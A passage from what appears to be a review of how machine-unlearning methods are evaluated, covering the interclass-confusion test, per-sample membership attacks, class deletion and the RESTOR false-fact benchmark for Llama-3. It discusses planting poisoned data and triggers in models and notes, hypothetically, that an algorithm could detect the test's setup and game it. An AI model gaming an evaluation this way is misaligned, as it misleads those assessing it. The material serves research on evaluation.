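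The shortcut would be less useful if the evaluator confused three classes in a cycle, labeling some cats "dog", some dogs "deer" and some deer "cat". A model that stopped predicting "dog" for a mislabeled cat would still have two likely answers left. The targeted-error formula in the IC paper already covers this case.

### Swapped labels and privacy requests

Most people who ask a company to delete their data supplied ordinary, correctly labeled samples, which affect a model far less than samples with swapped labels. An algorithm could remove the large effect of swapped labels but leave the small effect of ordinary samples, and the IC test would not detect this. Goel and colleagues largely accept this point, and in their 2024 paper they treat correcting a model and protecting people's privacy as separate goals that need separate evaluations.

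Averages are also a poor way to measure privacy. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues argue in *Gone but Not Forgotten* that people without a guarantee will care about the worst outcome for themselves, so evaluators should use the strongest attack available and report its performance at very low false-positive rates. The IC test's own membership attack doesn't meet this standard because it uses one threshold for all the images in a class.

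Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack, RULI, that treats each picture separately. The attacker trains 90 models on different selections of the data and runs the unlearning algorithm on them. For each picture, this gives two distributions of a model's confidence $c$: one for models that trained on the picture and then unlearned it, and one for models that never had it. The attacker then queries the real unlearned model and computes

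$$\Lambda = \frac{p(c \mid \text{trained on, then unlearned})}{p(c \mid \text{never trained on})}.$$

A high ratio suggests that the picture was once in the training data.

They ran the attack on random CIFAR-10 pictures and on "vulnerable" ones, which networks memorise strongly. The table gives the share of unlearned pictures that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the pictures the model had never trained on. Random guessing would also identify 1%. In the last column, the deletion set was half vulnerable pictures and half "protected" ones, which networks hardly memorise, and the figures are for the vulnerable half.

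| Algorithm | Random pictures | Vulnerable pictures only | Vulnerable pictures in a mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 Sparse (removes small weights, then fine-tunes) | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| GA+ (gradient ascent, then fine-tuning) | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |

These figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little. Over ten runs of the mixed setting, SCRUB averaged 11.8%. Accuracy on the mixed deletion set differed from the retrained model's by 7.5 percentage points for SCRUB and 7.75 for GA+, but the attack caught far more pictures after GA+. Matching the retrained model's error rate, which the IC test checks, is therefore weak evidence about privacy.

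The last two columns show that, for SCRUB and GA+, the vulnerable pictures were harder to unlearn when they shared a deletion set with protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this happens because the algorithms average their updates over small batches, so the vulnerable pictures in a mixed batch don't get the larger correction they need. This suggests a further problem for the IC test, because its deletion set contains only mislabelled pictures and may therefore be easier to unlearn than a realistic mixture. An evaluator could check by adding correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs to the deletion set and scoring only the mislabelled ones.

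Doing well on one kind of deletion doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, deleted the automobiles from CIFAR-10 and looked at how the models treated trucks. They trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from a model's truck score alone, then counted how many unseen automobiles it accepted. The results were:

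| Model | Automobiles accepted as trucks |
|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuned on retained data | 76.7% |
| SCRUB | 9.7% |
| SalUn | 6.5% |

All three unlearning algorithms reduced accuracy on the deleted classes to zero, so this usual measure could not distinguish between them. Unlike the retrained network, the SCRUB network mostly did not misclassify automobiles as trucks, which suggests that it had once learned to distinguish the two.

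In the 2023 IC experiments, SCRUB came close to retraining, while fine-tuning left most of the confusion in place. Here, fine-tuning did better than SCRUB. One plausible reason is that successful deletion reduces confusion in the IC test but increases it when a whole class is removed. SCRUB pushes a model away from its old answers, which helps in the IC test but can go too far when a whole class is removed.

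The best defence of the IC test is that it was built to test a different claim and takes little compute. It needs two training runs where RULI needs 90, so it makes sense as a first check on an algorithm that is supposed to handle any deletion. An algorithm meant only for privacy requests needs to withstand a per-sample attack, but it arguably doesn't need to pass the IC test, since its users will never delete thousands of mislabelled examples.

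### Tuning an algorithm to a known test

Grimes and colleagues ran 100 trials to choose each unlearning algorithm's settings, aiming for high accuracy and for a simple membership attack to do no better than chance. Algorithms that did well against that attack did not necessarily do well against stronger ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report a similar result, with especially large gaps from retraining among the newer algorithms designed to score well on the usual attack.

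There is no comparable study of the IC test, but it would be easy to exploit. An algorithm could check whether the labels in the deletion set come from only two classes and, if so, swap them and continue training. It would pass the test even if it handled other deletions badly.

Ordinary tuning can distort the result less obviously. The selection rule that Goel and colleagues recommended in 2024 rewards any changed prediction on the deleted samples. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, the original model already classified many of the swapped images correctly, so the rule would also reward changing those correct predictions.

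Skipping tuning can also make comparisons unfair. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which examines tests for models that take both images and text, lists identical settings for every algorithm as one cause of unfair comparisons. The fixed fine-tuning settings in the 2023 IC experiments may have had a similar effect.

An evaluator can at least choose the settings on one pair of classes and report the score on another. CIFAR-10 has 45 possible pairs and CIFAR-100 has 4,950, although each new pair needs its own training runs. Switching pairs protects against settings that suit only cats and dogs, but an algorithm that looks for exchanged labels would still pass the test. Goel and colleagues want future tests to include adversaries who know the unlearning algorithm and design the corruption to defeat it.

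### Language models have no fixed classes

A confusion matrix needs a fixed list of answers. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) contrasts classifiers, which have well-defined inputs and outputs, with language models, where a user can get the same knowledge by rewording a question or spreading it over several turns. A language model that no longer gives the planted wrong answer to one question may still give it to another.

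The closest counterpart to the IC test for language models seems to be the one that Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, designed. It also plants errors and checks whether unlearning removes them:

1. Start with a working model. They used Llama-3 8B, which gave the right answer for about 66% of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people.
2. Change some of the facts, for example by moving Nelson Mandela's birthplace to the United States. Have another model write 3,000 passages that contain the false versions, and train the first model further on them.
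3. Give the passages to an unlearning algorithm as the deletion set.
4. Ask about the facts again, and have a third model judge whether the answers are right.

In the most damaging version, accuracy fell to 44%. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) brought it back to 64%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 38%. NPO makes the deleted text less likely, but its updates get smaller the more the model has already changed.

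Rezaei and colleagues also separated forgetting from repair, which a single accuracy figure can't do. For a slightly milder corruption, they took the questions that the model had answered correctly before the false passages and wrongly after them:

| Algorithm | Right answer again | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL (pushes away from the corrupted model's outputs) | 39% | 50% | 11% |
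| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Gradient ascent removed most of the planted answers but usually replaced them with other mistakes, so it would score well on targeted error and badly on pair error.

NPO recovered the facts without any documents that stated them correctly, which seems to contradict the IC paper's claim that unlearning may require learning. The order of training probably explains the difference. Llama-3 had learned the true facts before the false ones, whereas the cat–dog network trained on swapped labels from the start and had no earlier, correct state to return to. Recovery was also more likely for the kinds of facts the model had originally learned well, such as citizenship, than for those it had learned poorly, such as causes of death. But when the researchers corrupted the data on five people more broadly, by putting their names into unrelated Wikipedia passages,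 accuracy fell from 67% to 31%, and no algorithm raised it above about 32%.

A test that starts from a finished model can use the uncorrupted model as the reference. The developer doesn't have to retrain anything, and so could test a far larger model than the IC test allows. But such a test covers only the data the model learned last.

Unseen data also matter here, because false facts about the 50 people made Llama-3 worse at the same kinds of facts about other people, much as swapped labels affect new images of cats and dogs. Many tests don't measure this effect. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* criticises tests of image-and-text models for scoring deletion only on the training examples. Accuracy on a deleted concept can be lower on those examples than on new ones, so the tests overestimate forgetting. When the aim is to delete an exact string, such as a password, testing on the training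 example may be enough.

Per-sample attacks also work on small language models. Naderloui and colleagues had GPT2-small and Pythia-70m unlearn memorised seven-token sequences, and their attack distinguished unlearned Pythia models from retrained ones up to 90% of the time. They think such attacks may be impractical for production-scale models because of the computation involved.

Unlearning tests have also been proposed for evaluating interpretability methods, which try to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. If a method has found the right parts, switching them off should remove that behaviour and leave the rest alone. SSD does roughly this by shrinking selected weights. Goel and colleagues suggest that its success with the image trigger makes interpretability a promising way to remove some kinds of poisoned data. The IC test would be a poor choice for evaluating interpretability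 methods, because switching off parts of a network can't teach it to tell cats from dogs. A method that had correctly located the planted confusion could therefore still fail. An image trigger or false facts added to a finished model would be a fairer test.
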